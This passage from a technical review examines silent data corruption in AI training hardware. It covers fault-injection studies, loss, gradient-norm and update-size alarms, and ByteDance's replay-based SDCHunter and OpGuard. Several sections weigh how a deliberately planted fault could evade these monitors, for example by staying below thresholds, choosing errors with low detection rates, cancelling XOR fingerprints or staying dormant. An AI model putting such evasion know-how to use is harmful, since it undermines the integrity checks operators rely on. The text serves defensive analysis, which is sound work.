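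Drift is also a poor measure of damage. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained groups of 100 small image networks that differed in only one source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. Every source caused about the same spread in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows caused a spread roughly as large. Any early disturbance, including one hardware error, can therefore cause the normal variation between training runs, and two models with very different weights can be equally good.

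Ma and colleagues therefore compared the effect of faults with that of changing the random seed, which determines how the training examples are shuffled. They fine-tuned the model again on a healthy node with a new seed and counted how many answers changed. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, the new seed changed 57% of the answers, while no faulty node changed more than 42%. They concluded that faults cause no more disagreement than a new seed does.

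Some faulty nodes changed the models more than a new seed did, most obviously Node 6, which ruined two. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the new seed changed 14.6% of the answers and six faulty nodes changed more, up to 21.5% on Node 9. However, all six scored higher than the healthy node with the original seed. The researchers tried only one new seed, and another might have changed more answers, so the ScienceQA result is weak evidence that faults do more harm than a new seed.

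### When the same kind of fault does damage

Three of the same researchers later pre-trained models on twelve rejected nodes to find out which training conditions make faults harmful. They counted a node as worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy node's. With cautious settings, none of the twelve counted as worse, and the largest increase was 0.17%.

When the researchers raised the learning rate (the step size η in the update formula) tenfold, five nodes finished worse and training on one node broke down completely. The higher rate also gave the healthy node a better final loss, so an operator would have good reason to choose it. The optimiser, Adam, scales each update using a running average of recent squared gradients. Extending that average from about 20 steps to about 1,000 also left six nodes worse off, by up to 3.1%.

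The effect of the faults also depended on when the faulty nodes began training. When the researchers started them at the high learning rate from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, after the warm-up phase in which the learning rate gradually rises, the largest increase in loss was only 0.05%. From a different checkpoint with different settings, however, five nodes finished worse, although the healthy node trained smoothly over the same period.

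Larger models could expose faults that smaller ones did not. One node made no errors with the standard model but produced "not a number" values with a model whose layers were more than twice as wide. Skipping the affected steps did not save the run. Limiting the size of individual gradient values reduced the damage in other experiments but did not prevent this failure. Another node computed correctly with layers 1,024 values wide but made errors at 2,048. A small training run used as a fleet test could miss both faults.

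In all these experiments, the researchers could measure the damage because they had a healthy run to compare with. The operator of a large training run has no such baseline, and so can't recognize a loss that is 0.5% too high. Loss spikes are ambiguous too, because the settings that made faults most harmful also caused more spikes on the healthy node.

Ma and colleagues suggest adding a group of devices, much like Meta's shadow machines, that would repeat another group's share of the batch at each step and compare the gradients. This would require modest extra computation, but coverage would also be modest. If each step's check covered one of 100 groups chosen at random, each group would be checked about once every 100 steps. A fault that corrupted 1% of one group's steps would then go undetected for an average of 10,000 steps.

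### Going unnoticed and having a chosen effect

The pre-training loss revealed none of the faults in these nodes, even though nobody had designed them to be hard to notice. A deliberate fault would probably need no special design to get past an engineer who watches only the loss and gradient norm, because both depend on the size and direction of an error and not on where it came from.

But a fault that nobody notices may also do no damage. Most of the fine-tuned models whose answers changed were about as good as those trained on healthy nodes, and a saboteur gains little from an effect that resembles reshuffling the data. Node 6 did ruin two models, but the operator would discover this when first testing the finished models.

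Making a model behave in a particular way is much harder. Errors in random directions partly cancel out, so over 10,000 steps they add up to about 100 times the size of one error, whereas errors that all point the same way add up to 10,000 times. A saboteur would therefore want consistent errors, but training would counteract them where they raised the loss. The saboteur would also have to choose the direction in advance, probably without knowing the model's design, its training data or which chip would hold which weights. None of the fifteen nodes provides evidence that a hardware fault can make a model behave in a chosen way.

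The curves from Amazon's fifteen nodes do not rule out a hardware fault that gives a model a chosen behaviour. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into small language models and found that some faults that barely moved the loss at first left the largest deviation at the end, though the damage was general rather than chosen. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes a probably state-sponsored piece of software that silently altered the results of selected scientific and engineering calculations, but its makers could choose which applications to target. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) calls the cumulative effect of hardware faults in AI training on a model's final behaviour largely unexplored.

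A saboteur with a less ambitious goal, such as making a competitor's models slightly worse, would not need this much control. The follow-up experiments suggest that ordinary faults can have that effect when training is unstable. However, the operator chooses the settings, and the same fault might have no effect under cautious ones.

### Only nodes that had already failed

All fifteen nodes were in the study because fleet tests had caught them. The results can therefore show which faults found by screening loss monitoring would miss, but not how many faults screening misses. A node with a deliberate fault that stayed inactive during the tests would have counted as healthy. If the provider had calculated the precomputed values on the same type of chip, even those values would not have exposed a fault shared by every chip of that type.

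Xia and colleagues also point out that the researchers could not choose where or when errors occurred. They had no physical access to the hardware, and the nodes later went back for repair and reuse. The pre-training runs were short, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs or larger models might have produced the loss spikes they saw only in fine-tuning.

Each model ran entirely on one node, which made the effects of a fault easier to see than in a large run. If a defective machine gives one of 100 equal groups a gradient error of 5.1%, averaging across the groups reduces the error to about 0.05% of that group's gradient. Averaging would not reduce the errors if a saboteur had planted the same fault in every chip and the errors all pointed the same way.

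## NVIDIA's LLM-PRISM and other fault-injection studies: which faults raise an alarm

Amazon's researchers could study only the faults that their rejected nodes happened to have. In a fault-injection study, researchers deliberately corrupt the training computation, so they can choose where the error occurs and how severe it is, and can repeat the experiment thousands of times. Three such studies from 2026 show which errors trigger a check for invalid numbers, a monitor for jumps in the loss or gradient norm, or a newer check inside the training step. All three studies simulated accidental faults, so any conclusions we draw from them about deliberate faults are inferences.

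### From a circuit fault to a training error

*LLM-PRISM*, by a team from NVIDIA and the University of Rochester, starts from the design files of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for AI training. Simulating a whole training run at circuit level would take far too long, so the team simulated only the parts of the chip that training uses most, such as its arithmetic units and caches, and fed them calculations recorded from a real training job. They forced one point in the circuit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 (a stuck-at fault) and recorded which output bits went wrong and in what pattern, collecting over 6,000 of these error signatures. One fault in a matrix unit corrupted 3-by-3 patches of the output, always in the same bit. Another, in a cache, corrupted a whole row of a matrix.

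The team kept only the signatures of faults that the chip's own protection had missed and replayed them inside NVIDIA's training software. Seven settings describe each fault. Three stay fixed during a run: which GPU is faulty, when the fault starts, and the error rate *r*, the chance that it corrupts a given step. The software redraws the other four each time the fault occurs: the layer, the type of calculation, how many numbers go wrong, and which bits flip. Redrawing them is reasonable for a defect, because a GPU keeps scheduling different work on the same faulty circuit. A deliberate fault might corrupt the same calculation in the same way every time, and the study tested no fault like that.

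The team trained two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each of the 7,664 runs started from scratch and used 16 H100s, one of them faulty. The team judged the finished models by perplexity, which is *e*<sup>*L*</sup> for a loss *L*, so lower is better. The smaller model reached 28.54 on healthy hardware. Repeated healthy runs varied by up to 1%, so the team counted a model within 1% of the healthy value as unchanged.

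### Four outcomes

Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended unchanged. That range depends on the mixture of error rates the team chose to test, so it is not the chance that a real defect is harmless. The loss curves fell into four groups:

| Outcome | What the fault does | What an operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Produces occasional invalid numbers, and training skips those steps | Isolated loss spikes |
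| Spike and degrade | Produces so many invalid numbers that the model stops learning | A loss that keeps rising |
| Silent degradation | Produces wrong but valid numbers that bias the weights | A smooth curve that ends too high |
| Gradual drift | Adds small, systematic errors, mostly in the backward pass | A normal curve |

An operator would notice spikes or a rising loss, but would notice silent degradation only if they knew how low the loss should have gone. Gradual drift doesn't show in the loss at all. Some of the 355-million-parameter models that had recovered from spikes or drifted gradually scored below the healthy models on two language tests, although their perplexity was close to normal. This is weak evidence of harm, since a new random seed can also change a model's answers.

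Faults that occurred in 0.1% to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. Damage appeared at rates of 5% and above, but it was uneven. With the FP16 number format and a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost exactly the fault-free value, but the 95th percentile was 192.4. Faults that started earlier in training did more damage.

A fault that must corrupt at least 5% of steps to do harm is fairly easy to find by replay. By the 3/*p* rule, rerunning about 60 random steps of the faulty GPU's work on a healthy GPU would give a 95% chance of catching it. But the 5% figure comes from random errors in small models, and errors chosen for their effect might do damage at a much lower rate.

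### The check for invalid numbers

Computers store fractional values in a form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent (the power of two), and the rest, called the mantissa, hold the digits. BF16, a common training format, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. A fault that flips the lowest mantissa bit of 3.0 changes it to about 3.016, while one that flips the exponent bit worth 8 changes it to 3 × 2<sup>8</sup> = 768. Large enough errors overflow to infinity, and operations such as infinity minus infinity give "not a number", or NaN.

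The standard alarm looks for these two codes in the loss. When it finds one, the software skips the step and halves the loss scale, a factor by which it multiplies the loss so that small gradients don't round to zero. The number format strongly affects how often a fault gets that far. For the smaller GPT-2, with the unchanged share calculated from the other two:

| Format | Unchanged | Finished with a changed perplexity | Crashed |
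|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

*LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because the models that survive are nearly as good as healthy ones. It is also the best of the three for exposing faults, for a different reason. Among the runs that a fault affected, about 40% finished without crashing in FP16, 19% in BF16 and only 1% in FP8. A crash is expensive, but nobody overlooks it. (The paper attributes the extra crashes to a narrower range of representable numbers, which cannot explain BF16, since its range is wider than that of FP16.)

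The check turned many FP16 crashes into spikes from which training recovered. Without it, some FP16 models finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal, and some BF16 models about 400% above. The check made such cases rarer, but extreme ones remained in FP16. In FP16, 14.6% of runs had an invalid loss at some point, and about 60% of those, or roughly 9% of all runs, finished with a worse perplexity. Since 11% of all runs finished with a changed perplexity, in about 2% the perplexity changed without the loss ever becoming invalid.

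Skipping a step also leaves the faulty chip in place, and the Amazon experiments in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* showed that it may not save the run. Operators would learn more if the software recorded which device produced the first invalid number and sent that device for testing.

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, can hide a fault. It limits the size of an update by multiplying the gradient by τ/‖*g*‖ whenever the gradient's norm exceeds a limit τ. If one faulty device makes the norm infinite, that factor is zero, which erases the whole gradient, including the contributions of every healthy device. Altenbernd and colleagues found that training then continues, driven only by the optimiser's running average of earlier gradients. Checking only the loss could miss this, so they also flag any step with an infinite norm.

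### What accidental errors look like in bits

In circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues, faults often produced zeros but rarely produced invalid numbers. The zeros came mostly from faults in control logic, which can stop a calculation from running and leave the memory with its initial zeros. A control-logic fault often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, while faults in arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values.

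Among values that were wrong but valid, the lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, because the circuits for exponents are simpler. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of these errors, whereas studies of CPUs had reported 72% to 98%. The errors also repeated at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8th or 16th position, because a GPU sends many numbers through the same circuit in turn.

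Tung and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this regularity to detect and locate faults. It might also help them recognise a deliberate fault, because an error pattern that no stuck-at fault in the design can produce would have another cause. But that cause could be a different kind of accidental defect, and a saboteur could choose a fault that produces an ordinary pattern.

### An alarm on the size of the update

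Detecting valid but harmful numbers requires checking whether a training step looks unusual. Altenbernd and colleagues based their alarm on experiments on a single GPU, in which they flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications. With a 60-million-parameter model in BF16, only flips in the top five exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Nearly all the harm came from faults in the backward pass, which raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10<sup>19</sup>.

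Their alarm depends mainly on how far the optimiser moves the weights. The Adam optimiser divides a running average *m* of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average *v* of its square, so the parameter moves by about

$$U = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each group of parameters, the software takes the root mean square of these movements. The largest of these values is *R<sub>t</sub>*, the update size at step *t*. During the warm-up phase it also measures μ, the average change in *R* from one step to the next. It then flags a step if

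$$|R_t-R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

where Δ*G<sub>t</sub>* is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step and α sets the sensitivity. The researchers chose α = 0.05. If the norm rises by 1, the update size must then change by 20 times its usual amount to trigger the alarm. If the norm rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough.

After an alarm, the software computes the step again before continuing. The team tested this on three models for 10,000 steps each, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted up to five steps:

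| Model | Final loss, healthy | With faults | With faults, alarm and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Recomputation removed all the damage, to the precision reported. Detection slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in the healthy runs. Without the alarm, each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps.

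These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. The team injected faults only into the two calculations where faults did the most harm, and flipped high exponent bits, which Tung and colleagues found to be among the least likely to flip. The team also switched the fault off during recomputation. A real fault might recur, and one triggered by particular data probably would, because the recomputed step uses the same data. Recomputing on a different device would avoid this unless both devices had the same fault.

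The formula also prevents any alarm when the gradient norm stays the same or falls, because Δ*G<sub>t</sub>* is then zero and the threshold for the change in update size becomes infinite. Zeros in a gradient would usually lower its norm, and zeros are the most common accidental corruption in Tung and colleagues' simulations. Altenbernd and colleagues did not inject such errors. A second threshold that does not depend on the gradient norm would make an alarm possible in these cases, but it would also cause more false alarms.

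### Small changes in the loss, lasting damage

Xia and colleagues tested whether the errors that disturb training most at first also do the most lasting damage, and found that they did not. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of training steps, and repeated this for each main calculation in two small language models. For each run they recorded the largest rise in the loss compared with a healthy run and the rise that remained at the end. Errors in the feed-forward submodule caused large rises that mostly faded, while errors in the queries and keys caused small rises at first but left the largest difference at the end.

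In the attention submodule, the model compares a query from one word with a key from every other word and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It uses these weights to mix information from the words. However wrong a query is, the weights still add up to 1 and the result is a mixture of ordinary values, so nothing looks extreme. But the model has drawn on the wrong words, and the backward pass adjusts its parameters based on that result.

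The team's protection scheme, TrainSDC, computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. In a few layers, it also measures how much each submodule changes the overall size of the numbers that pass through it, and compares each GPU's measurements with the median of the other GPUs'. If either check fails, TrainSDC repeats the step.

The third part makes errors in the backward pass less harmful by multiplying all gradients by 2<sup>15</sup> during the calculation and dividing them by the same factor before the update. For example, BF16 stores the exponent of a gradient of 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one millionth, as 107, or 01101011 in binary. The bit worth 16 is 0, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the stored exponent is 122, or 01111010. The same bit is now 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does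 almost no harm.

TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on a Llama model with one billion parameters and by 6.76% on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The team compared it with other alarms on the same faults. These are the results for the Llama model:

| Protection | Rise in final loss, 10 numbers corrupted at a time | Rise in final loss, 100,000 corrupted at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | Training failed |
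| Loss-spike alarm | 0.0172 | 0.115 |
| Check for invalid numbers | 0.0172 | 0.118 |
| Alarm of Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| TrainSDC | Practically 0 | 0.0006 |

The two simple alarms kept training from failing under the large errors but did not help with the small ones. The update-size alarm helped with both, but it slowed training by about 12% in this test, far more than its designers had measured.

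TrainSDC protected the model better than it detected faults. On the Llama model, its checks caught only 43% of the small errors in the forward pass. For small errors, most of the benefit came from scaling the gradients, which alone reduced the rise in final loss to 0.0003. Scaling raises no alarm, so it can protect a model while the faulty chip stays in service. An operator who wants to find bad chips would need to combine scaling with replay or regular tests.

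TrainSDC is designed for brief, random errors. Its double calculation would miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer twice, and a fault in every GPU would shift the median along with the individual values. The studies also differ on which part of training to check. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust, whereas *LLM-PRISM* found that errors there often crashed training and that errors in the weight gradients did little harm. The studies injected different error patterns and used different numbers of GPUs, which may explain the contradiction, but nobody has tested this directly.

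### What a gradient-norm alarm can see

Healthy runs also produce loss spikes, so every alarm needs a threshold. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Each time, its engineers restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that preceded it. This response would hide many hardware faults, because a spike caused by an intermittent fault would probably not recur after a restart.

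*ZClip* (2025) describes a common way to set the threshold. The software keeps a running average and standard deviation of the gradient norm and reacts when a new value is too many standard deviations above the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that the norm on healthy hardware averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and follows a normal distribution. An alarm at *z* standard deviations goes off when the norm exceeds 1 + 0.1*z*. An error of size *e* at right angles to the gradient raises an average norm from 1 to √(1 + *e*²), so it reaches the threshold when

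$$e = \sqrt{(1+0.1z)^2-1}$$

An error in the same direction as the gradient reaches it when *e* = 0.1*z*.

| Threshold | False alarms in 100,000 steps | Smallest visible error, same direction | Smallest visible error, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (*z* = 3) | 135 | 30% of the gradient | 83% |
| 1.4 (*z* = 4) | 3 | 40% | 98% |
| 1.5 (*z* = 5) | 0.03 | 50% | 112% |

If the 5.1% error from Amazon's nodes were at right angles to the gradient, it would raise the chance of an alarm at *z* = 3 from 0.135% to about 0.141% per step. Averaging makes detection even harder. If one of 100 equal groups of devices is faulty, its error must be 83 times the size of the averaged gradient to reach the lowest threshold in the table. An error that points against the gradient lowers the norm, so the alarm does not detect it unless it is more than twice as large as the gradient.

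Real gradient norms do not follow a normal distribution closely enough for these false-alarm rates to hold. *CAST* (2026) compared several methods for stabilising training and counted the steps on which the norm was more than double its recent median. In the example, that would be a ten-standard-deviation event and would practically never happen. Over 4,500 steps, the most stable method had one such step and the least stable had 422. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) shows that spikes can arise simply because extreme values are common in the training data. Operators therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on their own healthy runs, and they often raise the threshold afterwards.

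Early faults did the most damage in the GPT-2 experiments, and they could also go unnoticed among other loss spikes. In *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the training of an open language model, the vast majority of loss spikes came in the first 40% of training.

Thresholds could be lower if each alarm took less work to handle. If engineers have to stop the run and investigate every alarm, 135 false alarms are far too many. Software could instead repeat each flagged step on another device, which would add 0.135% to the computation for those 135 alarms.

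### Why a measured detection rate does not carry over

An operator can measure the false-alarm rate on healthy machines, and it doesn't depend on what a saboteur does. The detection rate does. Let *d*(*e*) be the chance that the alarm catches an error *e*, and *q*(*e*) the share of such errors in a test. The measured recall is then an average:

$$\text{recall} = \sum_e d(e)\,q(e)$$

Someone who designs a fault can choose a different *q*, concentrated on errors for which *d* is close to zero. Recall for that fault can be near zero even if it was 99% in the test, and tuning the threshold on more accidental errors does not change this.

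Xia and colleagues found that recall can vary greatly even among random errors. With the same alarm and thresholds, TrainSDC caught 86% of forward-pass errors on the Llama model when each corrupted 100,000 numbers, but only 43% when each corrupted 10. Location also mattered, and corrupting more numbers did not make errors in the attention weights easier to catch. Across both models, TrainSDC missed 45 such errors when they affected 10 numbers and 45 when they affected 100,000.

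Lower thresholds can catch more small errors, but they can also cause too many false alarms. In a separate test on the Llama model, the most sensitive setting caught all 48 small errors but gave false alarms on 16.5% of healthy steps. The next most sensitive setting reduced false alarms to 1.5% but caught only 17 of the 48 errors.

The alarms still limit the damage a deliberate fault can do, because a fault that stays below every threshold can add only a limited error in each step. To do much damage, it needs many steps, a consistent direction or a very sensitive target. Engineers could estimate the limit on damage by searching for the most harmful error each alarm allows, instead of averaging over random errors, but none of these studies did so.

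### Weight drift without a clean run

Even the gradual-drift runs in *LLM-PRISM* showed up in one measurement, the distance between the faulty model's weights and those of a healthy model trained on the same data. This distance grew steadily once the fault began, although it stayed close to zero at error rates of 0.5% and below. But calculating it requires a complete second run on healthy hardware, which the operator of a large training run doesn't have.

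Large training runs contain many copies of the same model, which can sometimes serve as references for one another. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* deals with errors in communication between devices, which make the copies' weights diverge. Comparing the weights would reveal such an error. However, if a device calculates a wrong gradient before the gradients are averaged, every copy receives the same wrong update, so the copies still agree.

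A clean reference for a short stretch of training takes much less computation. An operator could reload a checkpoint, repeat 100 steps on other machines and compare the weights. In a run of 100,000 steps, this would add 0.1% to the computation. With deterministic training, a single differing bit would reveal a fault, even if the fault had little effect on the loss. The check would miss a fault that was inactive during those 100 steps or that the other machines shared.

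## ByteDance's SDCHunter: what stress tests missed and replay found

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses replay in production to find GPUs that corrupt its training runs. Zheng and colleagues describe the system, SDCHunter, and 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. Ten of the 23 failed numerical checks in offline tests that used real training workloads. ByteDance found the other 13 because they disrupted live training.

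These disruptions looked like software bugs. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked again in the fifth and sixth at different steps. A coding error would normally appear at the same step each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. In another case, a GPU made an error while assigning pieces of text to parts of the model. The program crashed several operations later, in code that was correct, with a message about mismatched array sizes. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a bug before they considered a faulty chip.

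### Narrow triggers and no hardware signal

Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had raised each alert and counted how often the result was wrong. The rates ranged from 100% to 10<sup>−6</sup>%, or one wrong result in 100 million replays.

Whether a fault appeared depended partly on the kernel, the routine running on the GPU. GPU stress tests usually run plain matrix multiplication, but it was the first kernel to fail on only about four of the 23 devices. The number format also mattered. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in six formats on four GPUs. All four computed correctly in BF16 and FP16, the 16-bit formats common in training, but three failed in FP32 (32-bit) and three in FP64 (64-bit). A stress test that used only BF16 matrix multiplication would have passed all four. On one GPU, FP32 errors appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and they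 changed the results by less than 0.001.

The hardware's own monitoring did not distinguish the defective GPUs from healthy ones. Error reports, performance counters, status registers, clock speeds and temperatures all looked normal, and memory-error counts did not correlate with the corruption. But timing could have exposed one defective GPU, which got every FP64 product wrong and took 50 times as long as normal to compute them.

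Many of the faults also developed late. Only 25% appeared during burn-in, the testing before deployment. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, a further 10% by six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. By contrast, Alibaba's tests found about 90% of its known faulty CPUs before production. The error rate usually rose once a GPU began to fail, and the vendor's analysis suggests the cause is electrical resistance that changes gradually under heavy use. An acceptance test on delivery would have caught at most a quarter of these faults, and a deliberate fault that stayed inactive for a year would look like ordinary ageing.

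### How long the rarest fault takes to find

If an error occurs in one of every 100 million replays, the 3/*p* rule gives 300 million replays for a 95% chance of detecting it. At one second each, those replays would take nine and a half years. Extra machines would not speed this up, because only the faulty GPU can produce the error.

ByteDance usually confirms a defective GPU within an hour. If 300 million replays had to fit into an hour, each could last only 12 microseconds, enough for one small kernel but far too short for a training step. The lowest rates therefore probably refer to single kernels. If such a kernel runs 1,000 times per step, a rate of one in 100 million means one corrupted step in 100,000.

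Replaying whole training steps starts to require too much computation well before that point. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if an error visibly changes the loss in 0.01% of steps, finding the faulty GPU by ordinary replay takes about as much computation as training the model three times.

### Two very different figures for the same kind of test

The share of defective GPUs that offline tests find seems to vary widely, even within ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a recall of about 70% for NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics, a test suite for its GPUs. That figure comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which gives no sample size. In the evaluation by Zheng and colleagues, hardware diagnostic tools found 30% of the confirmed defective GPUs. GPU-Burn, which runs matrix multiplications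 continuously, found 20%, and PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, found 37.5%.

Lei and colleagues got a similarly low result when they ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had already corrupted data. The tests took hours and identified two of them. The team thinks this is mainly because all these GPUs had passed strict stress tests before joining the training cluster, so the faults that such tests find easily were already gone.

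An invented example shows how one test can produce both figures. Suppose 100 GPUs are faulty, and the test always finds 60 of them but has a 25% chance of finding each of the other 40. On average it finds 60 + 10 = 70, a recall of 70%. The operator removes those and puts the remaining 30 into service. Repeating the test on those 30 later would find only 25% of them on average, although neither the test nor the GPUs have changed.

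Pre-screening may not explain the whole difference. The studies used different groups of GPUs and possibly different versions of the tests. Eight machines are also a small sample, and finding two of eight is compatible with a recall from about 3% to 65%. Late faults complicate the comparison too, because a GPU can have no defect when it passes on delivery and develop one a year later.

A test's result can depend on when the machine last restarted. After diagnostics found a memory fault in one GPU, Lei and colleagues rebooted it, and it passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the diagnostics reported the same fault. An operator who reboots machines before testing them may therefore miss some faults.

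A fault designed to pass these diagnostics would be one of the hard cases, so the 70% figure would not apply to it, and even 25% could be too high.

### Making healthy machines agree exactly

SDCHunter uses the training job itself as the test, so nobody has to choose test content. This works only if healthy GPUs always produce identical results. They normally do not, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, BF16 can store 256 and 258 but not 257, so a GPU that adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right rounds back to 256 twice, while one that adds the two ones first gets 258.

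A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. It can also change when a network card fails and the communication software reroutes data. ByteDance prevents these changes by fixing the random seeds, the choice of kernels, the order of additions and the communication pattern. Training can still shuffle data or use random numbers if a replay can reproduce them. These settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

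ByteDance keeps the settings on during both normal training and replay, so a replay runs the same kernels in the same order as the original job. This makes a fault less likely to behave differently in the replay.

Shrinking the job would lose some of this. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same training on 64 GPUs instead of 128, the loss changed more than it did when they included a faulty GPU. A smaller replay can also leave out the faulty machine. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault that appeared in a job with 1,024 machines but not in a replay with 512, because the faulty machine was in the other half.

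### From an alert to one GPU

In a large training job, each copy of the model spans several GPUs, which hold successive groups of layers, called pipeline stages, and pass their results from one stage to the next. The copies normally work on different data, so their results can't be compared. SDCHunter changes that after an alert such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash:

1. It reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the copies into two equal halves.
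2. It gives both halves the same data, so that each copy in one half has a twin in the other.
3. Wherever one pipeline stage passes numbers to the next, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the numbers change. Healthy twins produce identical hashes.
4. If two twins disagree, a third copy on spare healthy machines shows which of them is wrong. ByteDance removes that copy's machines and restarts training from the latest checkpoint it has verified.
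5. Away from the main job, SDCHunter replays the problem step on the suspect copy and a healthy one. This time it compares the results layer by layer until it finds the first array of numbers that differs, the kernel that produced it and the GPU that ran the kernel.
6. It then replays the same work repeatedly on that GPU to confirm the fault.

The first replay takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour after the faulty group is isolated. Finding the exact GPU takes up to another hour but does not delay the job. Previously, diagnosis took several days. By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had dealt with 40 incidents.

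Wan and colleagues describe an earlier ByteDance method that replays a job twice on small groups of machines, with a different grouping each time. The faulty machine is the one that belongs to both failing groups. With 24 machines, for instance, machine 13 might be the only one in both the fourth group of the first round and the second group of the second round. This works only if the fault appears in both rounds, and a fault that appears in half of all replays has only a 25% chance of doing so. The method also removes some of the model's layers to save time, whereas SDCHunter keeps the full model because many faults depend on the exact workload.

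Hashing only at the pipeline boundaries added less than 4% to the running time in tests with 128 and 512 GPUs. Hashing after every kernel would locate a fault more precisely, but it added 684%. Heavy instrumentation also lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs and produced invalid numbers that had not occurred before. Zheng and colleagues think it changed the timing inside the chip enough to hide some of the errors. Amazon's Node 14 had behaved similarly. Step 5 uses much more detailed checks than step 3, so SDCHunter might trace a timing-sensitive fault to a group of machines, only for the fault to disappear before it can find the GPU. The safest response would then be to keep the whole group out of service.

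### What the evaluation counted

Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on confirmed defective GPUs and on errors that they injected into healthy training:

| Method | Defective GPUs found | Injected errors found | Average delay for injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | 17.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Loss and gradient norm | 25% | 16% (loss), 17% (norm) | 127 steps (loss), 109 (norm) |
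| Limits on the optimiser's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because it is a share of confirmed defective GPUs, and confirmation depended largely on SDCHunter itself. The total excludes any GPU whose fault never raised an alert or never recurred in a replay.

The 91% is better evidence because the researchers knew about every error they had injected. But SDCHunter found these errors after three steps on average, while the loss took 127 steps to react, so the comparison must have already been running before any alert from the loss. In production, the comparison starts only after an alert. If the only alerts came from the gradient norm, the full process could find no more than 17% of such errors. Crashes and other failures also trigger alerts, but a fault that only changes numbers slightly may not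 cause any.

OpGuard, which ByteDance also uses, can run without an alert to trigger it. In its debugging mode, it compares two runs and finds the longest stretch over which their results match bit for bit, so engineers can start looking where the results first differ. One single-bit hardware error took engineers 14 days of manual work, but only 30 minutes with OpGuard. Another mode checks the numbers that machines exchange during live training, adding about 1% to the running time. This way, Zhou and colleagues found 21 faulty machines, all of which had passed the vendor's health checks.

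A mismatch can come from a software bug rather than faulty hardware. OpGuard also traced 20 production failures, most of them software bugs, including several where the result depended on which of two operations finished first. An engineer could easily mistake a rare planted fault for a bug of this kind. Replaying the same operation on several machines helps tell the two apart, since a software bug can appear on any machine.

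OpGuard's fingerprints have a small weakness. They combine the numbers in an array with XOR, an operation that compares bits. In a plain XOR fingerprint, flipping the same bit in two numbers leaves the result unchanged because the two changes cancel out. Accidental errors would rarely all cancel, but someone could design a fault whose errors do. A hash that also depends on each number's position, with a secret key that changes from run to run, would make such a fault much harder to design.

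### Deliberate faults and the limits of replay

Replay is a strong test for a fault triggered by particular data, because it runs the real model on the real training data again. But the operator must make sure that each GPU receives the same data as the first time. Otherwise, if only one GPU is faulty, it might never again receive the data that triggers the fault.

A checkpoint restores the model but not the state of the chip, such as its temperature or the time since its last restart. A fault that depends on such conditions may not recur within 100 steps. Operators could make a recurrence more likely by keeping the suspect machines running between the alert and the replay.

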